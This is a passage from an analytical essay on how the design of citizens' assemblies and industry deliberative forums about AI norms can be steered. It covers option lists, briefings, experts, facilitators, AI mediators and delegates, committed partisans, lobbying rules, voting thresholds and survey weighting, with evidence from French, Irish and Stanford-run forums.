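How the options are divided can decide a vote even if every option is reasonable. Suppose 60 of 100 people want an AI agent to ask before it spends their money and 40 are happy for it to spend freely. If those are the two options, asking wins 60 to 40. If the list instead offers "ask before every purchase", "ask before purchases over $50" and "spend freely", the 60 may split evenly between the first two, and "spend freely" wins with 40 votes. Organizers can prevent this by having participants rate each proposal separately, as long as the list includes the right proposals.

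Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents* says the method gives people options and their trade-offs. Stanford's and Meta's announcements name organizations that checked the briefing materials, but not the people who chose the proposals. Stanford described the forum as a way to gather feedback on questions the industry was already considering, so the companies probably supplied at least some of the topics.

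The forum's best-known finding shows why the choice matters. Participants were cautious about letting agents handle medical and financial tasks, but became more open to it if agents protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. Requiring final approval looks careful compared with having no safeguards, but would look more permissive beside a proposal to keep agents out of medical decisions until an outside body had tested them. The finding is probably sound, since about eight in ten people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey also preferred agents that ask permission, but it does not show that people consider approval sufficient.

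Voting platforms such as Polis are more open because participants can add their own statements. Organizers usually write the first few, known as seed statements, to give early participants something to vote on. If all the seeds are about privacy, people will tend to add more statements about privacy. Someone also has to screen new statements for spam and duplicates, and a sponsor that does this itself can reject an unwelcome statement by calling it a duplicate of a milder one.

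The French convention had no list, so members had to write their own proposals, in enough detail for the government to turn them into law. This gave them more freedom than most assemblies have, and they used it to propose a new crime of "ecocide" and changes to the constitution, neither of which the government had asked for. It also made them rely more on experts and lawyers.

### The briefing text

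Those who checked the industry forum's briefing materials for balance and accuracy included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from Ashoka University and an institute of technology in Jodhpur, both in India. Some of the reviewers also served as experts in the live sessions.

The Collective Intelligence Project advised the companies, supplied survey findings and, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, convened the forum with Stanford and the companies. There is no evidence that the briefing was slanted. But an organization that helps run an event is partly checking its own work when it vets the materials, so outsiders have less reason to trust its approval than that of a consumer group with no other role.

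Reviewers are also better at catching errors than omissions. A briefing on AI agents that make payments could be accurate in every sentence and never mention who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. A reviewer who opposes the sponsor is the most likely to ask what is missing.

Some forums use a control group, whose members take the surveys but do not attend. In its report on Meta's June 2026 forum on AI wearables, such as smart glasses, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) explains that comparing the two groups isolates the opinion changes caused by the event. The comparison rules out other causes, such as a news story that broke the same week. It cannot show whether good arguments or a slanted briefing changed participants' minds, since both are part of the event.

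To detect a slant, organizers could give half of the groups the sponsor's briefing and the other half a version edited by a critic. With 503 participants, the two halves could differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone on an evenly divided question, and the margin would be somewhat larger because people in the same discussion group influence one another. The test would miss a mild slant, but it could reveal one large enough to reverse a 60–40 result.

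### The choice of experts

The French members considered the experts their most important source. In a survey at the last session, 92% of the 65 respondents named the invited speakers among the main sources of their opinions. Many members said publicly that a climate scientist's opening presentation had radically changed their attitude to climate change.

The governance committee invited these speakers mostly at its own discretion. Giraudet and colleagues found that it did not always explain its criteria or distinguish academics from advocates, and that it several times did not act on members' requests for particular experts. Speakers on the same topic usually took turns and could not challenge each other's evidence. One of the committee's co-presidents also spoke as an expert, and some committee members told the citizens what they thought of particular measures.

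Attac France, a left-wing campaign group, makes a related complaint in *Quelques critiques de la convention citoyenne sur le climat*. It argues that one of the convention's main faults was that nobody properly defined in advance what information the members would receive. It also objects that a committee managed the program day by day.

The organizers reply that members heard from nearly 130 speakers, including business people, trade unionists, campaigners and officials, and that members had requested some of them. A separate team of volunteer academics checked facts on request. Terra Nova also counts 23 hearings at which members could compare conflicting interpretations of a problem, which is hard to reconcile with the observers' description of experts taking turns. Both may be accurate if the members cross-examined the experts but the experts did not question each other.

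Hearing from many speakers keeps members from depending on any one of them, but it doesn't guarantee balance. If 100 of 130 speakers share an assumption, members will hear it 100 times. An AI company could produce the same imbalance without excluding anyone, by inviting a dozen engineers who disagree about how agents should ask for permission and one critic who doubts that companies should release agents.

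### The facilitators

Facilitators, also called moderators, keep a small-group discussion moving and make sure everyone can speak. Paolo Spada and James Vreeland's *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013) describes an experiment that tested what happens when facilitators take sides. The participants were 107 Yale students who were deciding the requirements of their own politics course. The students did not know they were in a study, and their votes were binding.

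The researchers randomly assigned the students to 24 groups of four to six within their regular class sections. Each group spent 15 minutes on the writing requirement, voted by secret ballot, and then did the same for the exams. Graduate students moderated, and each read three short scripted statements per discussion. The statements were neutral in some groups and argued for one of the two options in others, where the moderator also nodded or shook their head as students spoke.

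Even this limited intervention changed votes:

| Decision | Vote with neutral moderators | Moderator argued for the popular option | Moderator argued for the unpopular option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 83% for three short papers, 17% for one short and one long | Popular option gained 14 points | Unpopular option gained 20.5 points |
| Exams | 94% for a midterm and a final, 6% for one cumulative final | Popular option gained 6 points | Popular option lost 19.8 points |

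The effects in the last column are more reliable. When moderators backed the popular option, hardly anyone was left to persuade, and the gains were weakly significant or not significant. The moderators complained that the script left them feeling paralyzed, so a skilled advocate who could respond to each student might have had a larger effect.

A supposedly neutral speaking rule also changed votes. In some groups, students could speak for only one minute at a time, and nobody could speak twice until everyone had spoken once. In the writing discussion, this rule raised support for the unpopular option by 17 points regardless of what the moderator said. It had no significant effect on the second vote, so the result may not be robust. Still, it suggests that organizers should use the same rules in every group.

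The 20-point figure may not hold for an assembly on AI. Undergraduates may defer to a graduate student more than a 50-year-old nurse would defer to a hired facilitator. The undergraduates also had only 15 minutes. And the experiment can't separate the effect of the moderator's authority from the effect of the arguments.

Evidence from national deliberations is mixed. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a nationwide discussion of economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where the organizers had randomly assigned leaders to groups. According to Spada and Vreeland's summary, differences between leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' conclusions, and opinions moved toward the leaders' preferences. The researchers recorded those preferences a week after the discussions, so the groups may also have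 influenced the leaders, though probably not much.

In Tanzania, by contrast, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2022), in *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse*, found no evidence of facilitator effects in a national deliberative poll on how to use the country's natural gas revenue. They also separated the effect of information from that of discussion, and found that discussion had produced the changes in opinion. One of the researchers, James Fishkin, directs the Stanford lab that ran the industry forum and has promoted the method for decades. Still, the Tanzanian and Yale results are compatible, because deliberative polls use facilitators who are supposed to stay neutral, while Spada and Vreeland told theirs to take sides. The Tanzanian study suggests that neutral facilitation is achievable, but a sponsor that doesn't want it can still have facilitators take sides.

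The damage also depends on how many facilitators are biased. If a share *h* of the groups has a biased facilitator and each one shifts the vote in their group by *d* points, the total shifts by *h* × *d* points. If one facilitator in ten is biased and shifts their groups' votes by 20 points, the total would shift by only 2. A sponsor that trained all ten to favor its preferred answer could shift the total by the full 20. Organizers can look for a single biased facilitator by assigning facilitators to groups at random and checking whether any one facilitator's groups vote differently from the rest. This check can't detect a bias that all the facilitators share, because there are no unbiased groups to compare against.

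### Drafting the recommendations

Few assemblies write every word of their own report. In Ireland, according to Terra Nova, the chair took an active part in drafting proposals by interpreting what the citizens wanted, and both the chair and the citizens had to agree to the final text. The French convention had a support group of 14 experts to test ideas and a committee of six lawyers to turn them into legal language. Members could reject a legal text that didn't match their intentions, and the final report prints the citizens' wording beside the lawyers' so that readers can check what changed.

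The support group is harder to check, because it worked with members while they were forming their proposals. Giraudet and colleagues saw experts push for some measures and dismiss others. Facilitators stepped in only sometimes. The observers concluded that some proposals, such as those on buildings and European farm policy, strongly reflected the experts' views, while others, such as lower speed limits on motorways, went well beyond what most experts had suggested.

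The members then voted on the proposals in 44 blocks and approved 43 of them, nearly all by more than 85%. They had learned the voting rules only a few hours earlier, and many objected that they could not reject one measure without rejecting the whole block. The observers think this raised the approval rates.

Some commentators concluded that the members had been manipulated. Terra Nova replies that people who have spent nine months writing and amending proposals will naturally approve them, and that members had adopted 53 of 57 amendments shortly before. It adds that many voted yes because they trusted the working group that had studied the measure.

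That last explanation is plausible, but it points to a weakness in the process. Each member had helped draft only about a fifth of the measures, so an expert who won over one working group of about 30 people could get a measure approved by the whole convention, including about 120 people who had barely examined it. Members need time to question the other groups' proposals, and a separate vote on each one.

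Giraudet and colleagues judged that the organizers had strongly influenced the process without taking away the members' freedom of choice. The best evidence of that freedom is the carbon tax and the members' refusal, by 60% to 80%, to put most of their measures to a referendum, as several prominent organizers had encouraged them to do. But the members had seven sessions in which to gain confidence and push back, which is much more opportunity than participants in a short online forum have.

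### AI mediators

An AI mediator reads what participants write and drafts a statement on behalf of the group. The best-known one is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind. Participants submit written opinions, the model drafts statements that the group might agree on, and it revises a draft after participants criticize it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in a large British study rated the Habermas Machine's statements above those of human mediators.

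People can like a statement that leaves out what they care about most. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of combining opinions into one statement, using ten discussions from their own platform. Statements that stayed close to the views everyone shared tended to be vague, while statements that named a specific action lost some people's support.

The model's instructions made a large difference. Two methods used the same model and the same opinions, but one prompt also told the model to be specific. On a five-point scale of how easily a policymaker could act on the result, one AI judge gave the ordinary statements 1.8 and the specific ones 3.9, and a second gave them 1.4 and 2.9. A sponsor that preferred a harmless statement of principle to a binding rule could get such a statement by changing a line of the prompt.

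The judges disagreed much more about which statement represented the participants better. The OpenAI judge chose the specific statement 26% of the time, and the Anthropic judge chose it 87% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only ten discussions. But a sponsor that relied on a single AI judge to certify a statement as faithful could get opposite answers depending on whose model it used.

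The same concern applies to AI facilitators. The industry forum used an AI-assisted platform built by a Stanford team, not supplied by the sponsoring companies. In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned 671 people in Finland to discussions with an automated moderator online, a human moderator online or a human moderator in person. They predicted that opinions would change by similar amounts in all three. Even if that holds for a neutral automated moderator, a biased one could still sway opinions. Using a single model to facilitate every group is equivalent to setting *h* at 100%, and comparing the groups would not reveal its bias. To detect it, organizers would have to assign groups to models from different developers and include some human facilitators.

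### AI delegates

Low and colleagues' platform, Habermolt, lets AI agents take part in place of people. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions, writes opinions and ranks statements, often without consulting the user again. When the researchers analyzed it, the platform had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

The agents' opinions resembled one another. Within each discussion, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes were no more distinctive, and agents that users ran on other software were just as alike. The researchers suspect that the opinions reflected the models' defaults on the topic rather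 than the users' views.

Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who join such a platform are unusual, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But anyone running a consultation on AI norms should worry about any gap of this kind. A thousand delegates that run on two or three companies' models might mostly repeat what those companies trained the models to say, which would look like agreement among a thousand people.

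Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Once a week, the platform emails each user about one of their agent's actions, chosen by another AI model. A sponsor that wanted to use delegates responsibly could interview each person on the specific topic and count an opinion only after that person had approved it. This would remove most of the time savings that make delegates attractive.

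### Advisory boards of opposed interests

One countermeasure is to put a board whose members disagree in charge of the briefing and the choice of experts. Attac supports a version designed by the French association Sciences Citoyennes. Its board has about ten members, including experts with widely differing views, who must agree on the whole information program before the citizens meet. Two specialists in the procedure guide them. For a forum on AI agents, the board might include an AI developer, a bank, a consumer group, a trade union and a disability organization.

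Such a board would probably have noticed if a briefing on payments left out refunds. Its weakness is that members must agree. A member who dislikes the process can block the text or walk out, as the beverage industry did in Sydney. Members may also agree to leave out a subject that none of them wants to discuss. The French governance committee was diverse and decided by consensus, but it still treated nuclear power as settled.

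Organizers can reduce both problems by requiring agreement only on a short factual section and giving each side the same number of pages for its own case. If a side walks out, an independent person can stand in for it, as for an absent witness. The board should be able to add proposals to the list as well as object to those already on it, and the sponsor should publish any objections it overrules.

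### Open calls for evidence

An open call lets anyone point out an omission, including people too obscure to be invited. The French convention received about 3,400 public contributions through its website. Organizers regularly summarized them for the members, who hardly used them because they were already overwhelmed with information. Contributions that organizations published under their own names occasionally came up in the discussions.

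In practice, the call mainly helped groups people already knew about. A call on AI behavior would also attract manufactured comments, though these matter less when organizers collect arguments instead of counting them. For the call to be useful, somebody other than the sponsor has to group the submissions by argument and publish where the briefing covers each one or why it leaves it out. Members can then read a few pages instead of 3,400 contributions.

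### Witnesses chosen by the members

Members who can call their own witnesses depend less on the organizers' list. The French experience suggests that an informal right to request witnesses is too weak, since the committee granted some requests and did not follow up on others. A firmer rule would reserve a fixed share of speaking time, perhaps a quarter, for witnesses the members choose by vote.

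However, members can only request witnesses they know about, and the opening presentations shape their idea of what is missing. The advisory board could help by publishing a long list of available witnesses that gives each person's employer and funders. The process also needs a gap between sessions for members to think and for witnesses to prepare, which a single online weekend does not provide.

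### A separate body that sets the agenda

Terra Nova argues that the sponsor should neither organize the process nor appoint the organizers on its own. It also wants independent guarantors, appointed by France's highest courts, to hear complaints. The industry forum met part of this standard because a university ran it. But six companies collaborated on a forum about their own products, so the organizers have good reason to publish who proposed each question and which suggestions they rejected.

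A body that is independent of the government still has views of its own. The French governance committee was one such body, and one of its co-presidents, Laurence Tubiana, headed the European Climate Foundation, which campaigns for climate action. Terra Nova concedes that nobody with relevant expertise is neutral and relies on a diverse membership instead. Even some of the French guarantors, whose job was to protect impartiality, told members what they thought about the referendum.

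Affected people could also set the agenda. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes a pilot assembly in Colchester, England, in which affected communities helped shape the agenda from the start. This could bring in questions that neither companies nor academics would think of. It also encourages organized groups to present themselves as the community, so the assembly's organizers need to explain how they chose whom to work with.

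Independence also costs money. The French convention cost €6.7 million, and even a global assembly independent of the AI labs, such as the one Landemore and Tang propose, would need a funder. A body that has to ask its sponsor for next year's budget will be reluctant to add a question that might embarrass the sponsor. A company could instead pay the full cost into an escrow account before anyone drafts the question, with no right to withdraw it.

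The members should have a final check on the agenda. Organizers can open the first session by asking them what the question leaves out, then let a majority add a topic. The French members removed the carbon tax without such a rule, but nobody offered them a vote on whether to discuss nuclear power.

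## Committed partisans inside randomly drawn groups

In the earlier lottery example, a faction that made up 1% of the public won about nine of the 100 seats in an assembly on medical chatbots because its members accepted invitations more readily than other people did. Suppose all nine are committed members set on winning over the other 91.

Committed members may simply have good arguments. If one of them explains how a chatbot's dosage advice put a relative in hospital, and others change their minds, the deliberation has worked as intended. Committed members can also talk more than their share and make disagreement unpleasant, so that others go along without agreeing. They can also work with an outside group, which might draft their amendments or approach other members between sessions. The final vote may look the same in each case, but only pressure and hidden coordination would amount to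 capture.

### Seating nine members at ten tables

Members of an assembly do much of their talking in small groups. If organizers seat 100 people at random at ten tables of ten, each table has a 37% chance of getting none of the nine committed members, a 41% chance of getting one, an 18% chance of getting two and about a 4% chance of getting three or more. The chance that at least one of the ten tables gets three or more is about 41%. If organizers draw new random tables for each of six sessions, the chance that this happens at least once rises to 96%.

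Organizers who know the members' views can prevent this by seating the nine committed members at nine different tables. With random seating, about 59% of the other members share a table with at least one of them in any one session. Separating the nine raises that share to 89% (81 of 91), so more people hear the faction's case, but each hears it from one person with no ally at the table. This is probably a good tradeoff, since a lone advocate has to rely on arguments.

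Some assemblies already balance their tables. Barrett, Verpoort and Gal (2024), in *A New Heuristic Algorithm for Balanced Deliberation Groups*, cite the Citizens' Assembly of Scotland, which sorted its tables by political view, age and gender at its second weekend. Their software starts with a random seating plan and then swaps pairs of people. It allows a swap only if neither table becomes less balanced on any of the chosen traits, and it also tries to give people new tablemates in each session. These aims can conflict, because balancing many traits at once leaves few possible seating plans, so the same people keep meeting.

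The software can balance opinions across tables only if members report them honestly. Members have less reason to lie than volunteers do before a lottery, because they already have their seats. A committed member who hides a view is, in effect, assigned to a table at random, as they would be without the software.

Letting members choose their own groups is much riskier. If 100 people split into five topic groups of 20, all nine committed members could join the one that drafts the rules on medical questions and make up 45% of it. The French climate convention avoided this by assigning members to its five working groups by lot.

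### The 25% experiment

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) suggests that a determined minority can overturn a group's convention once it makes up about a quarter of the group. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players met a random partner from their group, and both typed a name for a pictured face at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who pushed a different name.

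In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the other players switched. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The researchers explain the sharp change with a simple model, in which players remember roughly their last 12 partners and use whichever name they expect to pay best. If 15% of partners use the new name, a player has about a 0.07% chance of meeting it in at least seven of 12 rounds. At 25%, the chance is about 1.4%, 20 times as high. Each player who switches makes the others more likely to switch.

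The experiment doesn't show that three committed members could convert a table of ten. The players were only trying to match their partners. They had no reason to prefer one name to another and couldn't argue for either. Members of an assembly often care which rule wins, and they aren't fined for disagreeing with a neighbor. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to be universal, and earlier theories put it anywhere from 10% to 40%.

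As in the game, assembly members who mainly want to agree may follow a minority that won't budge. Members have some of the same incentives as the game's players if they must reach consensus before they can go home, but not if the assembly ends with a private ballot.

### Whether discussion distorts opinions

Committed members could also set off group polarization, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leans. If eight of the ten people at a table mildly favor letting chatbots refuse medical questions, most of the arguments they hear will be on that side, and the two doubters may keep quiet. Sunstein (2000), in the *Yale Law Journal*, quotes a description of members growing "more reluctant to bring up items of information" that contradict the emerging consensus. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* extends the concern to democratic bodies and to juries deciding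 how heavily to punish a company.

Evidence from deliberative polls is more reassuring. In 21 of them, held in Britain, the United States, Bulgaria, China and elsewhere, 5,736 people discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups. Researchers put every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue for three distortions:

- **Homogenization:** members' opinions move closer together.
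- **Polarization:** the group's average moves toward the nearer extreme.
- **Domination:** the group's average moves toward the starting opinions of its more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated and the better off.

| Distortion | How often it occurred | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022, a slight move toward the middle |
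| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 |

If opinions moved in no particular direction, each distortion would occur about half the time, and the results are close to that. People did change their minds, though, with the average participant moving by 0.20, most of a step on a five-point scale.

Some of the researchers helped develop deliberative polling, so they had an interest in the outcome, though they published their data. A bigger limitation is that they measured the influence of advantaged people rather than partisans. Their figures include a retired teacher who has campaigned against chatbots for years only as an educated person. Averages can also hide rare cases. If 4% of tables had three committed members, and each of those tables moved by 0.2, the overall average would move by less than 0.01. For the same reason, a single captured table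 does little harm to the overall vote unless it drafts text for everyone else.

Deliberative polls also remove several sources of pressure. Participants do not have to reach a joint decision, moderators discourage shows of hands, and everyone fills in an anonymous questionnaire at the end. The findings therefore apply well to an event like the 2025 industry forum on AI agents, but less well to an assembly that spends months negotiating a text.

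In experiments at town hall meetings on the federal budget, the nonprofit AmericaSpeaks seated nearly 3,000 people at random tables of eight to ten, each with a facilitator. The pattern of persuasion at the tables did not fit group polarization. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* describes experiments by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues with 3,128 people in 330 random discussion groups. Discussion did not necessarily make people conform, but the researchers couldn't tell which features of the events prevented conformity.

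None of these studies planted committed members in a group discussing policy. That experiment would be easy to run, and a company that plans to rely on assemblies to set norms for its AI's behavior could fund it.

### Talkative members

Assembly members notice when a few people take over. Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury (2023), of the French research institute CRÉDOC, evaluated France's convention on the end of life, whose 184 members met for nine sessions between December 2022 and April 2023. Of the 123 members who answered their survey, 53% thought the facilitation had largely helped the least confident people to speak, and 40% thought it had only partly helped. One member complained that "leaders" in the working groups stifled less determined members, and that facilitators sometimes let loudmouths ignore the speaking order.

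The survey probably understates the problem. Manual workers made up 8% of the convention but 1% of the respondents, and people who felt talked over may have been less inclined to respond. The body that ran the convention also commissioned the evaluation.

According to *Symposium* (2018), on the IACL-AIDC constitutional law blog, surveys after each weekend of the Irish Citizens' Assembly found that most members felt free to speak and respected by the others. On some weekends, they were a little less sure whether anyone had tried to dominate.

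Neither set of complaints shows that the talkative members were committed to a cause, and they may just have been confident. In a 2017 article, Siu, the Stanford researcher who reported on Meta's forums, reviews research showing that men tend to speak longer than women in deliberations and to interrupt them. But in earlier work on deliberative polls, Siu had found that advantaged and disadvantaged participants spoke for about the same length of time, so good organization can probably even out speaking time.

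In an hour's discussion among ten people, an equal share of the time is six minutes each. If three committed members on the same side take 12 minutes each, the other seven have under three and a half minutes apiece, and the group hears one side for more than half the session. The political scientist Marina Lindell cites research suggesting that people who know less about a subject change their opinions more. A one-sided hour would therefore sway a group most if its members had not absorbed the briefing.

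### Lobbying after the draw

A lobbyist gains much more by persuading a seated member than by persuading an ordinary voter. The organizers have already chosen the hundred people whose views count, so an outside group only has to learn who they are.

The French climate convention is the best-documented case. Gaborit, Jeanpierre and Rozencwajg followed all the sessions and interviewed members, organizers and activists for *Les frontières négociées des assemblées citoyennes* (2022). Activists wanted the convention to consider carbon quotas for air travel, a subject missing from its initial questions. In January 2020, members of Extinction Rebellion and La Bascule, two environmental movements, gathered outside the building to talk to the public and to convention members. A few activists turned up at the members' hotel. Others met them at "Clim'Apéros," evening drinks where members presented their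 progress and took comments. At one in November 2019, Extinction Rebellion activists complained that the debates were neglecting aviation.

The convention's governance committee at first encouraged such contacts because its recommendations would need public support. After some groups pushed for the quota, a committee member close to the environmental movement asked them to stop trying to influence the convention's members.

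Much of this contact was open, and some of it was useful because it gave members an idea the organizers had left out. Assemblies hear outside witnesses partly to learn of such omissions. But members met these activists without hearing a reply from the other side. According to Gaborit and colleagues, the activists also hoped to free members from the expectation that they propose only what the public would accept. The observers can show that the lobbying took place, but not what the members would have decided without it.

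Members who were active in the media or at events outside the convention often also spoke up most inside it. The long gaps between sessions widened the difference between active and passive members. Some members already held office, such as a Bordeaux wine grower who sat on a local council. Others ran in the municipal elections of spring 2020, during the convention, and some won seats for the first time. Screening members at entry cannot detect political ambitions that the assembly later creates.

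Industry mostly used a different route. *Who's after the French Citizens' Climate Convention*, published by Multinationales, a site critical of large companies, describes a lobbying campaign by the car, aviation, agrochemical and advertising industries that began once the proposals were public. It argues that the campaign weakened the resulting bill. A well-connected group has little need to persuade 150 randomly chosen members if it can go directly to the officials who receive their report. Lobbying seated members may therefore appeal most to groups without that access.

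### Rules on contact

Before Ireland's Constitutional Convention began work in 2012, some of its 66 citizen members had agreed to take part only if their names stayed secret, because they feared that interest groups would bombard them, according to The Irish Times' *Citizens on Constitution body to have anonymity*. The convention's chair, Tom Arnold, then warned interest groups that they might lose the chance to address the convention if they lobbied members heavily, as The Journal's *Lobby groups warned over intensive lobbying of constitutional convention* (2012) reports.

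This threat, like the later Irish assembly's automatic exclusion of private lobbyists, deters only groups that want to be heard. It also doesn't stop a committed member from phoning their own organization every evening.

Secrecy protects members but makes the assembly harder to trust. The Irish plan to hide members' names drew public criticism, and the members agreed to release some details. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide by a nonprofit that promotes assemblies, recommends protecting members' privacy so that nobody can bribe or lobby them, and keeping small-group discussions private. Jersey's parliament kept the members of its climate assembly anonymous and barred observers from contacting them, under threat of exclusion.

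Nobody seems to have tested whether such rules reduce lobbying, but they take little effort to adopt. Organizers could also add a log in which members record any approach about the topic, then publish the entries without members' names and invite the other side to respond. An honest member who met an activist at dinner could then mention it without embarrassment. A coordinated faction would leave its contacts out, but another member who witnessed one might report it.

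In an assembly on AI norms, the log should also cover conversations with chatbots. A member who asks the sponsor's chatbot to evaluate the draft rule is in contact with an interested party, even if nobody at the company intended it.

### Speaking time and voting

Facilitators can give everyone a turn before anyone speaks twice, and an automated moderator can keep time without personal favoritism. The evidence that this limits committed members' influence is weak. Farrar and colleagues told some moderators to be active and others to be passive and found no effect on opinions. The Yale experiment on biased facilitators found that a strict speaking rule changed one of two votes, but did not find that it brought the result closer to what students really wanted. Equal time is still worth having, mostly because it is fair to quieter members.

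Organizers can also delay when people take sides. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on using assemblies to govern data, describes discussions in which members exchange experiences and arguments before learning that they are expected to reach a decision. Members who have not yet announced a position can change their minds without losing face.

A secret final ballot protects members who went quiet under pressure, because they can vote differently from how they seemed to lean in discussion. Here too, the evidence is weaker than the argument. In experiments by Farrar and colleagues, making each person's survey answers public had no effect on opinions. But the people in those groups had little to fear from one another, so the result may not apply to an assembly with an organized faction in it. Organizers could learn more by taking a show of hands at each table and then a secret ballot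 on the same question. If 70% raise a hand for a proposal and 55% vote for it, some of the support at the tables probably came from politeness or pressure.

A supermajority rule makes it harder for a faction to pass its own proposals. *From Clicks to Consensus* reports that assemblies often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75% of members support. If all 100 members vote and the nine vote together, they need this many of the other 91:

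| Rule | To pass a proposal they want | To block a proposal they oppose |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 42 (46%) | 41 (45%) |
| More than 75% | 67 (74%) | 16 (18%) |

The higher threshold makes blocking far easier. This matters when a company runs the consultation, because its existing norm usually stands if no proposal passes. A faction that likes the current norm would need to win over only 16 people. Organizers can reduce this advantage by publishing the vote on every proposal, including those that failed, and by putting the existing norm to the same vote. If 70% want a change and 30% would keep the existing norm, the company should not be able to report that the assembly recommended nothing.

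### Members who already have firm views

Part of the public holds strong opinions about AI, so a group drawn to resemble the public should include such people in proportion, even though excluding them would be simpler. In the lottery example, the faction was entitled to about one of its nine seats, and only the other eight are a problem.

Excluding people with firm opinions would also tilt the result whenever one side has more of them. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a rule. Among every 100 people, 20 firmly support it and 10 firmly oppose it. The other 70 are less sure, with 30 leaning in favor and 40 against. An assembly drawn only from the less sure would start with 43% support (30 of 70) instead of 50%.

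People with firm opinions may still be willing to listen. More than half of the members who answered the survey on the end-of-life convention said that they had changed their minds on its central question. Most of them could not have predicted this on an entry form. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) is also consistent with real persuasion. It links changes of opinion after deliberation to members taking up well-reasoned arguments, though this association does not prove that the arguments caused the change.

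That convention also made use of its firm minority. When members with minority views on assisted dying complained that the others weren't hearing them, the governance committee let people meet for a time in groups that shared an opinion. Of the members surveyed, 57% thought this had helped the debate, while 27% thought it had limited the clash of views. The minority also received half of the speaking time and half of the space in the final report. This equal split is generous to a small faction, and an interest group with nine seats could get half of a report that way. It suits a document that sets out reasons, provided that the number of votes on each side appears next to them.

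Organizers can therefore set rules for members' conduct and leave firm opinions alone. Before the first session, members could agree to disclose outside help with their proposals, respect the speaking rules and stop contacting other members between meetings if asked. Someone who repeatedly breaks these rules can be replaced by an alternate from the same demographic group. An independent guarantor should make that decision, because a sponsor with that power would eventually use it to remove critics.

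## Weighting the answers

Volunteers, paid panelists and even people drawn by lot rarely match the population exactly. Analysts can correct some of the mismatch by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others.

### How weights work

An answer's weight is its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the respondents. Suppose people without a college degree make up 60% of a country's adults but only 200 of the 1,000 adults who answer a survey about chatbots. Each of the 200 gets a weight of 3 (60% / 20%), and each of the 800 graduates gets a weight of 0.5 (40% / 80%). If 70% of the people without degrees and 40% of the graduates want chatbots to refuse medical questions, support for refusal is 46% before weighting and 58% after.

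This correction makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on 200 people. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of people chosen at random who would give an equally precise answer. If *w* is each person's weight, it is:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The weights in the example add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000, or 500. This raises the margin of error on an evenly divided question from 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points. Epoch AI used this formula for its 2026 poll on AI use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania poll of 1,320 American adults, reports a loss that reduces its effective sample to about 790.

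Analysts usually weight on several traits at once by raking. They adjust the weights until the sample matches the population on age, then adjust them again to match on education. The second adjustment slightly upsets the match on age, so they repeat both steps until the sample matches on both traits.

Large weights also give people a reason to lie. If 20 of the graduates in the example said that they had no degree, their share of the total would rise from 1% to about 5.5%. Volunteers for a lottery with quotas have the same reason to claim a scarce trait. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which limits what a liar can gain but leaves the sample less like the population.

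### A faction that matches the census

In the hypothetical city described earlier, a view held by 10% of adults made up 53% of the responses because its supporters were ten times as likely to answer. If those supporters are spread evenly across every age, sex and region, the view has 53% support among young and old respondents alike. Analysts can count young people more heavily if too few of them answered, but the weighted average will still be 53%.

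Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who answered have the same opinions, on average, as the people who didn't. An email to a campaign's supporters can make this false in every group.

Demographic weighting often removes little of a survey's error, even when nobody is campaigning to influence the results. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared answers to 24 questions from more than 30,000 interviews in three online panels with high-quality federal surveys. The raw results were off by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and the best weighting they tried still left an error of about 6 points. Complex statistical methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points, and using 8,000 interviews instead of 2,000 reduced the error by only 0.2 points. Adding political traits, such as party and voter registration, to the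 basic demographics reduced it by 1.4 points.

### An exact formula for the error

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out how far a sample's average will be from the truth, whether or not the sample is random. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, writes the error as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that answered. The spread of opinion, σ, is the standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between answering and holding the opinion. It is zero if people on both sides are equally likely to answer.

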